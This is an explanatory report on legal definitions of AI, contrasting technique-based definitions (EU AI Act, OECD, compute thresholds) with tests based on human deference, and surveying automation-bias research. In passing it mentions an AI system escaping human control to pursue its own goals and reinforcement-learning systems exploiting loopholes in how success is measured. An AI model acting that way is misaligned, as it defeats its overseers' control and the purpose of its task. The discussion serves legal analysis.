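# Defining regulated AI by human deference rather than technical architecture

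## What it means to define regulated AI by deference

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) has to define which systems it covers. Lawmakers usually do this by describing the technology, for example by covering systems that learn from data or infer how to produce their outputs. They can instead describe what people do with the output. The law then covers a program when people let its output settle a question they would otherwise have judged for themselves, however its developers built it. Lawmakers already use versions of this idea for medical software and for automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, mostly without presenting it as a definition of AI.

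A law's scope rule determines its coverage. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) explains that such a rule specifies what the law regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when. Disputes about the meaning of "AI" concern what the law regulates. A typical statute applies to "AI systems" and defines the term in a separate clause, so any flaw in the definition becomes a flaw in coverage. Schuett draws six requirements for a good definition from European and American legal principles. It should exclude cases that need no regulation and include those that do. It should also be precise, understandable, easy to apply with the information people normally have, and flexible enough to outlast technical change. Schuett argues that existing definitions of AI fail the first three requirements and clearly meet only the last.

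Companies covered by a law's definition of AI may have to test their systems, document them or notify the people affected, while other companies have no obligations under that law. Drafters often write these definitions carelessly. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed one hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would classify a basic calculator as AI, and another third had no definition. Deciding which systems to cover can also become a project's main task. New York City set up a task force in 2017 to address the city's use of automated decision systems, and a city agency objected that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. O'Shaughnessy (2022) recounts in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* that by the end of its eighteen months, the task force had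 narrowed its aim to little more than saying which systems should be subject to oversight.

### One hiring tool, built three ways

Suppose a company receives a thousand applications for a job and uses a tool to score each one from 0 to 100. In the first version, the tool is a spreadsheet formula, and someone in the personnel department decided that it should award five points for each year of experience and twenty for a relevant degree. In the second, a developer trains a statistical model on the company's past hiring decisions, and the training process sets the weights. In the third, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, processes each résumé and produces a score with a short justification. In all three versions, the recruiter follows the tool's score for nineteen out of twenty applicants.

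A definition by technique separates these three tools. The European Union's AI Act, for example, depends on whether a system infers how to decide. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the example of software that rules on asylum claims, which falls outside the Act if it applies rules that humans wrote and inside if it infers how to decide, even if it runs on logic and never learned from data. By the same reasoning, the Act excludes the hiring formula but covers the trained model and the language model. The language model also brings in further duties, because the Act has separate rules for companies that supply general-purpose models. The company's legal position therefore differs for each tool, even though the recruiter does the same job with all three.

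A deference test is any scope rule that depends on how far people follow a system's output or are meant to follow it. Such a test can treat all three versions alike because the recruiter gives each one the same power over the applicants.

Schuett would resist defining regulated AI this way. Schuett argues that a recruiting system using a simple statistical approach does not pose the same risks as one using supervised learning (training on labeled examples), since a trained model can reproduce bias in its examples. That is a fair point about where errors come from, but a less convincing reason to leave the simpler tool unregulated. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, British regulators used an algorithm to derive grades from teacher assessments and historical data. O'Shaughnessy notes that its statistical methods were decades old, but it raised the same problems of bias that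 people associate with complex systems, and senior civil servants resigned over it. A hand-written hiring formula can do similar damage. For example, awarding five points per year of experience disadvantages anyone who took time out to raise children. Technique affects what errors a tool makes and how easily anyone can find them, but whether an applicant loses an interview because of an error depends on whether the recruiter defers to the tool.

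### Deference, reliance and automation bias

Reliance is any use of a system's output in reaching a decision. Deference is the strong form of reliance, in which a person accepts the output instead of judging the evidence themselves. A recruiter who reads the file, forms a view and then adjusts it slightly because of the score is relying on the tool without deferring to it, while one who decides from the score alone is deferring.

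Philosophers of knowledge draw nearly the same distinction. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two ways of treating the output of a system that is more reliable than its user. The output can be a preemptive reason, which replaces the user's own reasons, or a contributory reason, which the user adds to them. (Lange calls both "deference"; here the word means only replacement.) The argument for replacement is that if a system reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own judgment will on average make the result worse. Lange's main worry about replacement is that AI systems rarely show the hesitation or faulty reasoning by which people catch a human expert's mistakes, so users may assume that the system has already considered everything they know. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis then has no basis for noticing that it is wrong. As a compromise,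 Lange proposes deferring by default but reconsidering when the question lies outside the system's validated field, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably missed.

Deference to an AI tool is not always a mistake. If the hiring tool picks better employees than the recruiter can, following it nineteen times in twenty may be sensible. Lawmakers can therefore use a deference test to identify the tools whose quality matters most, since nobody is likely to catch those tools' errors later, but not to identify misuse.

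Automation bias is narrower than deference. It is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, and it takes two forms. The recruiter can follow a wrong score and reject a strong candidate, or she can miss a forged certificate because the tool did not flag it. Its opposite is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A scope rule based on automation bias would be very hard to apply, because a regulator would first need to know the right answers, and a company seldom learns how the candidates it rejected would have performed. A rule based on deference at least avoids that problem.

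### Intended, possible and actual deference

"How far people follow the output" is ambiguous, and a legislature can attach legal consequences to any of three facts.

A definition based on deference can depend on whether the developer intends people to defer to the system. A vendor may sell a hiring tool as an aid to recruiters or as a replacement for the first round of screening, and its manuals and advertisements are evidence of which it intends. A regulator can examine these before anyone uses the tool. But the vendor writes them knowing what the law says, so it may word them to avoid regulation.

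The legislature can instead go by whether the user could check a score and overrule it. A recruiter would need the time, training and information to check it, and the authority to overrule it. The three versions of the tool may again give different results under this test. Anyone can recompute a spreadsheet score by hand, but the trained model may have hundreds of weights that mean nothing to a recruiter, and the language model's written justification may not reflect how it arrived at the number. Technique therefore still matters under this kind of deference test, but only to the extent that it affects a person's ability to check the score.

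The remaining option is to define deference by what users actually do, such as whether this recruiter opens the files, how long she spends on them, and how often she departs from the score. This comes closest to what matters to applicants, and it is the only version certain to treat the three tools alike. But it depends more on the workplace than on the product. The same software could be regulated at one company but not at another, and its developer might have no way of knowing.

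Existing statutes and rules combine tests of what a human reviewer could do with tests of what the reviewer does. California's privacy regulations, for instance, count a human reviewer as involved only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, has authority to change the decision and actually analyzes the output along with other relevant information.

### Where deference sits among legal definitions of AI

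Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, published a handbook for lawmakers in March 2026 that sorts legal definitions by descent. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, trace almost every definition in existing or proposed law to one of four families:

- "Artificial intelligence", from the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which offers five overlapping descriptions, several of them about human-like or rational performance.
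- "AI system", from a 2019 recommendation of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. This family stresses capability and autonomy, and the EU AI Act's main definition belongs to it.
- "Automated decision system", from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that members of Congress introduced in 2019 and have reintroduced since without passing it.
- "General-purpose AI", from the EU AI Act's rules for models that can perform many different tasks.

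Nicholas Garcia's introduction warns against treating the families as rival schools, since drafters routinely borrow from several at once.

Definitions in the automated-decision family already set their scope by effect on decisions. The 2022 version of the bill covers any system, software or process that uses computation and whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". All three versions of the hiring tool qualify at a company large enough for the bill to cover. Critics object that such definitions would include spreadsheets. B Cavello, who wrote the entry on the 2022 bill for Adams and colleagues, accepts this, arguing that spreadsheets are consequential technologies when people use them to make consequential decisions. California's regulators took a similar position in 2025, exempting spreadsheets and calculators only where they do not replace human decision-making.

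Not all of these definitions require deference, however. The 2022 bill covers a score that serves as one basis among several for a decision, whether the recruiter defers to it or only glances at it. The Canadian government's definition likewise covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers", whereas California's requires replacement or something close to it. These definitions all use a system's effect on a decision to define scope, but they differ on how strong that effect must be.

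Definitions in the OECD family also mention influence. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a literature review, found that the standard account describes an AI system's function as generating outputs and influencing its environment. But any amount of influence counts, and it need not affect a person, so even a program that adjusts the heating in an empty building influences its environment in this sense.

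"Deference test" is a name for a feature that several laws share, and no author appears to have proposed deference as the general definition of AI. Weitzel sorts the elements of existing legal definitions under headings such as autonomy, adaptiveness, inference, outputs and likeness to human intelligence, and none of the headings concerns how far people follow what a system produces. The closest proposal is probably in Dahlke's *A.I. go by many names* (2024), which calls for a "sociotechnical" definition that combines technical function, human purpose and users' changing expectations of autonomy. But Dahlke also requires that a system infer concepts, which would exclude the spreadsheet. Schuett would drop the term "AI" from scope rules and define coverage by technique, application and capability.

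Nobody has gone further, with good reason. People defer to thermometers, kitchen scales and satellite navigation, so a law that covered everything they defer to would be far too broad. Deference can work as part of a scope rule if another part limits the subject matter, as the 2022 bill does by listing critical decisions on employment, housing, health care and similar matters.

### The case for deference and the questions it raises

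The core of the argument is that a score affects an applicant only when someone acts on it, and this holds even where a human formally decides. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) points out that some résumé-screening programs reject a first batch of applicants before any recruiter sees them. Programs that only rank applicants can have much the same effect, because the ranking determines who appears on the first few pages of results. Tenant-screening products even disqualify people without giving the property manager the details needed for an independent decision. If a law is meant to protect people from bad decisions, it makes sense to regulate a tool when it gains control over them.

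Techniques also change faster than statutes. O'Shaughnessy observed in 2022 that the OECD's 2019 definition, which listed predictions, recommendations and decisions, arguably missed systems that generate text and images. The OECD later revised it. According to Eleanor Tursman's timeline in Adams and colleagues, automated-decision definitions needed no such update after ChatGPT. If a company replaces its trained model with a language model, little changes from its applicants' point of view, and under a deference test the company's legal position need not change either.

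The two definitions also create different incentives. If the law defines AI by technique, the company can escape it by going back to the spreadsheet without removing the bias. Under a deference test, the honest way to avoid regulation is to have the recruiter examine the applications, which is roughly what the law was meant to achieve.

A company could evade a deference test by falsely claiming that its human reviewer exercises independent judgment. If a job title and a signature were enough to support that claim, the test would cover very little. Ben Winters, writing on the 2019 bill in the same handbook, thinks its wording makes it very easy for companies to avoid coverage by describing their processes as less automated than they are. New York City's law on hiring tools exempted those with human oversight, but *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*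 (2025) cites research showing that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. The paper recommends setting scope along several dimensions instead of a single threshold.

A rule is easier to avoid when nobody can measure what it depends on, and it is not obvious that anyone can measure deference well enough for a court. A recruiter who agrees with a screening tool on nineteen applicants out of twenty might never open a file, or she might just as easily read every one and agree because the tool is good. A definition based on technique has an advantage here because, as Schuett says, it is easy to find out whether a system uses a given method, and a developer knows the answer before selling anything.

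Suppose the company lets the language model send the rejections itself instead of advising a recruiter. The tool now has more power over applicants, but no recruiter reads its score, so on a narrow reading nobody defers to it. Cavello sees a related gap in the 2022 bill, which never defines "decision". If a decision is an outcome with consequences, the bill covers AI agents, which carry out actions on a user's behalf. But a company's lawyers could argue that no decision took place if the word refers to a psychological process. One could reply that the company deferred in advance, when it authorized the tool to act without approval, but the test would then be how an organization delegates a task, rather than how a person treats advice.

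## Definitions by technique and capability

Most AI laws apply whether or not anyone follows a system's output. Some define AI by how a system works, usually in wording taken from the OECD. Laws aimed at the most powerful models instead use the amount of computation used in training as a rough indicator of what a model can do. Much of the appeal of such rules is that a developer can apply them without knowing who will use the product.

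### The OECD definition and the EU's inference requirement

The OECD currently defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" for explicit or implicit objectives. The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, as long as they can influence a physical or virtual environment. The OECD can only recommend this definition, but many governments have adopted it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* traces most definitions in regulations and technical standards back to the OECD's work.

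The 2019 version covered only systems with "human-defined objectives". Weitzel objects that this would exclude a system that had escaped human control and was pursuing its own goals, the kind of system a legislature would most want to cover. Weitzel thinks the newer phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" has the same defect, because an implicit objective is one that the explicit objective implies. The European Commission reads the phrase more broadly, to include goals that an observer can deduce from a system's behavior, and that reading would cover the escaped system.

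Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act repeats the OECD definition almost word for word, adding that a system must operate with some autonomy and "may" adapt after deployment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the article into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers anything computational. Because of the word "may", a system need not adapt. A program is autonomous enough if it produces an output that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly. Whether a program counts as an AI system therefore depends almost entirely on whether it "infers".

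To decide whether a system makes inferences, the Commission looks mainly at how developers built it. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, lists two kinds of technique that enable inference: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches, in which experts supply facts and rules and a program reasons from them. It excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission therefore counts spam filters, language models and early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. It excludes database queries, ordinary spreadsheets, chess programs that search for moves using hand-written scoring rules, and forecasts that repeat last week's average temperature.

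The Commission's definition clearly excludes the spreadsheet version of the hiring tool, but people also wrote all the rules in the medical expert systems it includes. The difference seems to be that an expert system chains its rules together to reach conclusions nobody wrote down in advance, and this is a matter of degree. If the personnel department entered "five points per year of experience" into a reasoning engine instead of a spreadsheet cell, the tool would look much more like AI in the Commission's sense, yet each applicant would get the same score as before. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the draft guidelines, finds no obvious logic behind the examples and says they magnify the recital's contradictions about human-written rules.

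### When a trained model counts as AI

The trained version of the hiring tool can be a borderline case too. Suppose its developer used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact about an applicant a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With x₁ years of experience, and x₂ equal to 1 for a relevant degree and 0 otherwise, the formula is:

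p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. If it gives a degree four times the (positive) weight of a year of experience, the model ranks applicants in the same order as the spreadsheet, in which a person chose to award twenty points for a degree and five for each year of experience.

Lawyers disagree about whether a logistic regression model is AI. The European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". When the draft guidelines appeared, Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* (2025) that logistic regression was excluded. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the exclusion covers regression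 only where it helps some other calculation run better, so a regression that assesses people for public benefits is still AI. The Commission kept the disputed wording in its final text.

ICCL's reading is probably better, since the Commission's examples in that passage are weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, which involve no decisions about people. But a vendor could also point to the exclusion of systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Taken literally, the Act would not cover a hiring model that predicts no better than a trivial baseline, even though recruiters should be especially wary of following such a model. The Commission also treats long-established use as a sign that a system does only "basic data processing". A system like the British grading algorithm of 2020, which used decades-old methods, might therefore fall outside the Act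 even though the Act lists exam grading as a high-risk use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these questions.

Article 3(1) has applied since February 2, 2025, but so far it has few consequences for hiring software. An amending regulation of May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

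### Overbroad definitions

Weitzel objects mainly that "infers" covers too much. A cups-to-liters chart and a sundial both derive new information from an input, and on Weitzel's reading, Minecraft and Microsoft Word both meet Article 3(1). Recital 12 is meant to prevent this by requiring that inference go beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel replies that even a large language model is basic data processing in bulk, because Alan Turing showed that a machine that only reads, writes and moves along a paper tape can perform any computation. This argument proves too much, because things made of the same basic elements can still differ in ways that matter legally, as a contract and a ransom note do. A better objection is that the Act never defines "basic data processing", which left the Commission to rely on makeshift signs such as a method's age.

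A definition that covers too much does less damage under the Act than one that covers too little. The Act imposes no duties on most systems that meet its definition, as the Commission notes, because it then sorts them by use. Microsoft therefore loses little if Word counts as AI. But a hiring tool outside Article 3(1) can never be high-risk, even if it rejects many people. Reliance matters only at the sorting stage, where Article 6(3) exempts some tools with little effect on decisions and Article 14 requires human oversight.

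Weitzel would err toward a broad or narrow definition depending on the area being regulated. A law on autonomous weapons should define AI broadly because missing a weapon could be disastrous, while missing some systems is acceptable in a law on telemarketing. Weitzel would also replace "inference" with machine learning in the definition. That would settle whether logistic regression counts as AI, but it would permanently exclude systems built on hand-written rules.

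### What one hundred definitions contain

Weitzel's review shows how common these elements are. Weitzel searched news reports, tracking services, law firms, think tanks and individual countries for AI-specific texts that governments or international bodies had adopted. The resulting sample is neither complete nor random, and despite the adoption criterion it includes bills such as Canada's C-27, which never became law. Weitzel then coded every word of each definition by hand and grouped similar terms, such as "learning" and "adapting".

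| Element | Documents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| A particular physical basis, usually a machine | 48 |
| Described as a "system" | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Generating outputs | 42 |
| Resemblance to humans | 36 |
| Objectives | 33 |
| No definition at all | 32 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| A named architecture, such as neural networks | 17 |

Excluding the thirty-two documents that contain no definition, about four-fifths of the definitions mention autonomy or decision-making. This is the element closest to deference, but none of the documents defines decision-making, and drafters generally treat autonomy as a property of the machine. A program that only makes recommendations can count as barely autonomous even if its users follow them every time. Weitzel points out in a footnote that a developer could get around a clear autonomy requirement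 by having the system present its recommendation so confidently that the average user would approve it without scrutiny.

Some of that confidence can come from the mathematics. Many machine-learning systems end with a softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each option's score and converts the results into probabilities. Scores of 3 and 1, for example, become 88 and 12 percent. Weitzel thinks this overstates certainty, although how much depends on the training. For employment law, Weitzel suggests replacing the general term "autonomy" with autonomy over a particular decision, such as firing someone. That comes close to a deference test, provided the law looks at who really makes the decision.

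Definitions that name an architecture are clearer but become outdated. A law on abusive images that referred to generative adversarial networks, the usual way to generate images in 2018, would not have covered the diffusion models that had replaced them by 2024.

### Computing power as a threshold

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models". According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), such a model must be general in its outputs, adaptable to many tasks and trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law applies to anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so a developer can have duties before the model is finished. Most duties apply only to developers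 with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The chapter containing that rule has applied since August 2025.

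Weitzel sees advantages in counting training operations. The threshold is clear, and it applies to a model instead of a "system", whose boundaries are hard to find when programs constantly call code that other people own. But a legislature has to guess which quantity will keep tracking a model's power. OpenAI's o1 model improved mainly by doing more computation after the user entered a question, which a count of training operations does not include.

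Training costs can also fall faster than legislatures act. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. Less than four months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed several leading models and cost about $5.5 million to train. SB 53 has no cost condition, but it would not have covered DeepSeek-V3 either. The company reported about 2.8 million chip-hours of training. Even if each chip had run at two quadrillion operations per second, roughly its maximum, training would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of California's threshold. Some observers doubted the company's figures, and a regulator that relies on developers' own numbers will face the same difficulty.

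The threshold is almost irrelevant to the hiring tool. The spreadsheet and the regression are far below it. The language model may be above it, but the resulting duties cover catastrophic risks and apply to the company that trained the model, so they don't help a rejected applicant. If the employer switched to a small model that gave the same scores, even those duties would no longer apply.

### Schuett's criteria applied to deference

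The first four of Schuett's six requirements for a legal definition follow from the principles of proportionality, effectiveness and legal certainty, while the other two, practicability and flexibility, are only good legislative practice. Schuett advises lawmakers to decide which risk they want to reduce and then define the property that causes it, instead of defining "AI". That property can be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as moving physical objects. A law can also combine these, for instance by covering police use of facial recognition that relies on supervised learning.

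Schuett's list does not include deference. The closest item is automated decision-making, which Schuett defines as deciding without human involvement, so it excludes a tool that only advises a recruiter. But Schuett's advice still supports considering deference. If the risk is that someone misses out on a job because of an unnoticed error, part of the cause is that nobody examines the output.

| Requirement | Technique, as Schuett rates it | Deference, by the same standard |
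|---|---|---|
| Does not cover too much | No: includes harmless game-playing programs | No, unless the law also limits the subject matter |
| Does not cover too little | No: no single technique accounts for the risks | Partly: includes hand-written rules but misses harm that needs no one to follow an output |
| Precise | Yes | No, unless the law fixes a degree |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Yes | Hard for developers, easier for deployers that keep records |
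| Flexible | Unknown | Yes |

A definition based on deference does worst on precision and practicability. A recruiter who follows nineteen scores out of twenty in March might follow fifteen in April, and a legislature would have to specify which rate counts and over what period. Testing the vendor's intentions or the user's ability to check the output would be more precise, but neither test would measure how often recruiters defer to the scores.

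Schuett's ratings for technique, however, are somewhat generous. It is easy to say whether a developer used supervised learning, but the dispute over logistic regression shows that it is much harder to say whether a system "infers". The EU chose this abstract word partly so that the definition would still apply as the technology changed, but that made the definition less precise. Schuett accepts that broader wording has this drawback.

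Classifying a tool by technique also depends partly on how it was built. If a developer copies the weights from a trained regression into a spreadsheet, the file looks exactly like one that the personnel department wrote by hand. The Commission's focus on how developers build a system suggests that the copied weights might still count as AI. An inspector could not tell the difference from the file alone, but the developer's records could settle it. A deference test also needs records, but from the employer, who may never have kept any.

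### The case for technical definitions

The best practical argument for technical definitions is that they can be applied before a product is sold. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their training data, test before launch and build in event logs. A developer who learns after a year of sales that recruiters defer to its hiring software cannot go back and choose better training data. If a regulator waits for evidence of deference, some of the harm will already have happened.

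Under a technical definition, a product is also either regulated for every customer or for none, so the vendor can determine its status once and buyers can find out before they sign a contract. Under a test of actual deference, a vendor with five hundred customers must either treat every sale as regulated or guess which customers will defer to the product enough to bring it under the law.

Technique also affects dangers that exist before anyone relies on an output. One is opacity, since the individual parameters of a large language model may have no readable meaning. But a definition does not need to refer to technique to account for opacity, because a test of whether the user can check the output already does so.

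Dangerous behavior and capabilities are a stronger reason to define regulated AI by technique and capability. Schuett points out that a system built with reinforcement learning can damage its surroundings because its goal doesn't account for them, or exploit a loophole in the way its developers measure success. This can happen even if nobody follows the system's advice, which is why capability matters so much for AI agents. A person who wants a model's help with a weapon may check every line of the output and reject whatever looks wrong, which makes the danger worse even though the person isn't deferring to the model.

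## Why people follow automated advice

A deference test makes sense only if people let automated advice settle questions they could have judged themselves. Psychologists first studied this in aircraft cockpits. In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave some pilots an automated checklist that wrongly told them to shut down the healthy engine. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75 percent of these pilots shut it down, although other instruments contradicted the checklist, compared with 25 percent of pilots using a traditional checklist. Researchers have since found similar behavior in doctors and in people screening job applicants, but its strength varies widely, and some experiments have found none.

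### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone follows a wrong prompt, as these pilots did, and an error of omission when someone misses something the system did not flag. Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment with eighty students, published in 1999 and described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered on a screen while they watched a map and gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

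In one experiment, an automated aid failed to announce six of a hundred events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The correct reading was on the screen each time. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

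Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the hundred events, compared with 84 for students without it, because the aid was usually right. People can therefore show automation bias while using a tool that improves their decisions overall.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed that 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made the most commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). Checking takes effort, and people tend to do less of it when they think something else is doing it for them.

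Professional pilots behaved similarly on a simulated flight. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire alert, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On a questionnaire afterward, they answered that such an alert was not enough to diagnose a fire. A recruiter may be just as sincere when she says she would never reject anyone on a score alone, and still do it.

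### Weak and strong automation bias

People can follow wrong advice because they never looked at the evidence against it, or they can look and follow it anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. A recruiter who rejects a candidate without opening the file shows the weak form. If she reads an excellent file and still rejects the candidate because the score is low, she shows the strong form. (Jovchevski and colleagues reserve the word "deference" for the strong form, but in both cases the score settles the question.)

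Skitka tested which form explained the commission errors. In three further experiments, two hundred students read about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear plant in which a computer and the gauges gave conflicting information. This time the researchers showed the students both sources and stated how reliable each was, so the students did not have to look for the contrary evidence. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so the students had no general preference for the computer. They mostly chose the more reliable source, although in the car and nuclear scenarios they also leaned toward whichever source called for action. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw.

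Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students use simulated prescribing software. They found that in simple cases, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8 percent and omission errors by 33.3 percent compared with no advice. Students who had the software looked up less of the information that could have exposed its mistakes.

But people do sometimes abandon their own judgment to follow an AI. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's conflicting one. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct one with an error 38 times. Klingbeil and colleagues used a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a partner after seeing how the partner had behaved before.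 Among players who judged that the partner would very probably let them down, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent did when advice labeled "AI" encouraged them to. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect.

The pathologists may have been reasonable to switch. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence, and an expert who is unsure of her own estimate may do well to accept a second opinion. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that over-trust depends on what the system can actually do, however confident the user feels. They describe a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant with an irregular income creditworthy, but accepts the scoring system's "high risk" label despite knowing that the system has data on few such applicants. Their argument is convincing for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the score, but less so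 for the pathologists, who lost only slightly more by switching than they gained and could not have known in advance which switches would turn out badly.

A deference test doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it isn't meant to identify misuse. Weak and strong bias still require different evidence. Records showing that a recruiter never opens files would reveal the weak form, but such records would not reveal the strong form, because a recruiter with that bias opens every file.

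### Workload, experience, past accuracy and accountability

If people defer to save effort, they should defer more when checking is harder, and the evidence largely supports this. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) review the research and report that automation bias grows when more tasks compete for someone's attention, when the task is harder and when the output is harder to verify. People with a heavy workload may over-rely even on a system they do not trust. Too little work can also lead to over-reliance, perhaps because people stop concentrating. But people look more closely when missing something would have serious consequences.

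Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make the pathologists follow bad advice more often, but when they did follow it under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

Experience offers some protection, as a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how twenty-seven radiologists rated fifty mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written those ratings themselves, making the first ten correct to establish the product's credibility and twelve of the next forty wrong.

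| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not predict errors in a real clinic, where a product that was wrong on three mammograms out of ten would probably not stay in use. In a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots made more omission errors, possibly because years of reliable automation had given them little reason to keep checking.

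The mammography study began with ten correct ratings on the assumption that people learn to trust a system that has been right. Dzindolet and colleagues found that, even before using either, most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one. Past accuracy creates a problem for any rule that depends on human review. As a tool improves, reviewers have better reasons to follow it and see fewer errors, so they may be less ready for the errors that remain.

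In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues held some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference to how careful they were. Pilots who already felt accountable, however, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Accountability can also increase deference, depending on what people have to answer for. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behavior but preferred to use them anyway, because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. If an employer makes its recruiters justify every departure from the score but not agreement with it, they have a good reason to agree whether or not they trust the tool.

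### Experiments with language models

Language models give fluent reasons along with their answers, and doctors can ask them about almost anything. A randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested what happens when those answers are wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed twenty hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers gave half the doctors access to unaltered recommendations and, for the other half, inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

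Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, against 90.5 percent. The trial shows that errors in the advice affected the doctors' diagnoses even though they did not have to consult it. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone. Part of the gap may exist because the doctors with flawed recommendations lacked correct advice in those three cases, rather than because they were misled.

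Other experiments did include a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than with no advice. So at least some of the harm comes from following wrong advice, not just from lacking better advice.

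Hiring experiments are closer to the recruiter's situation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with recommendations from a simulated AI, which in some conditions favored candidates of a particular race. Participants saw a job description and five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Without AI advice, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. With biased advice, they chose the candidates it favored up to 90 percent of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace AI, quotes this figure.

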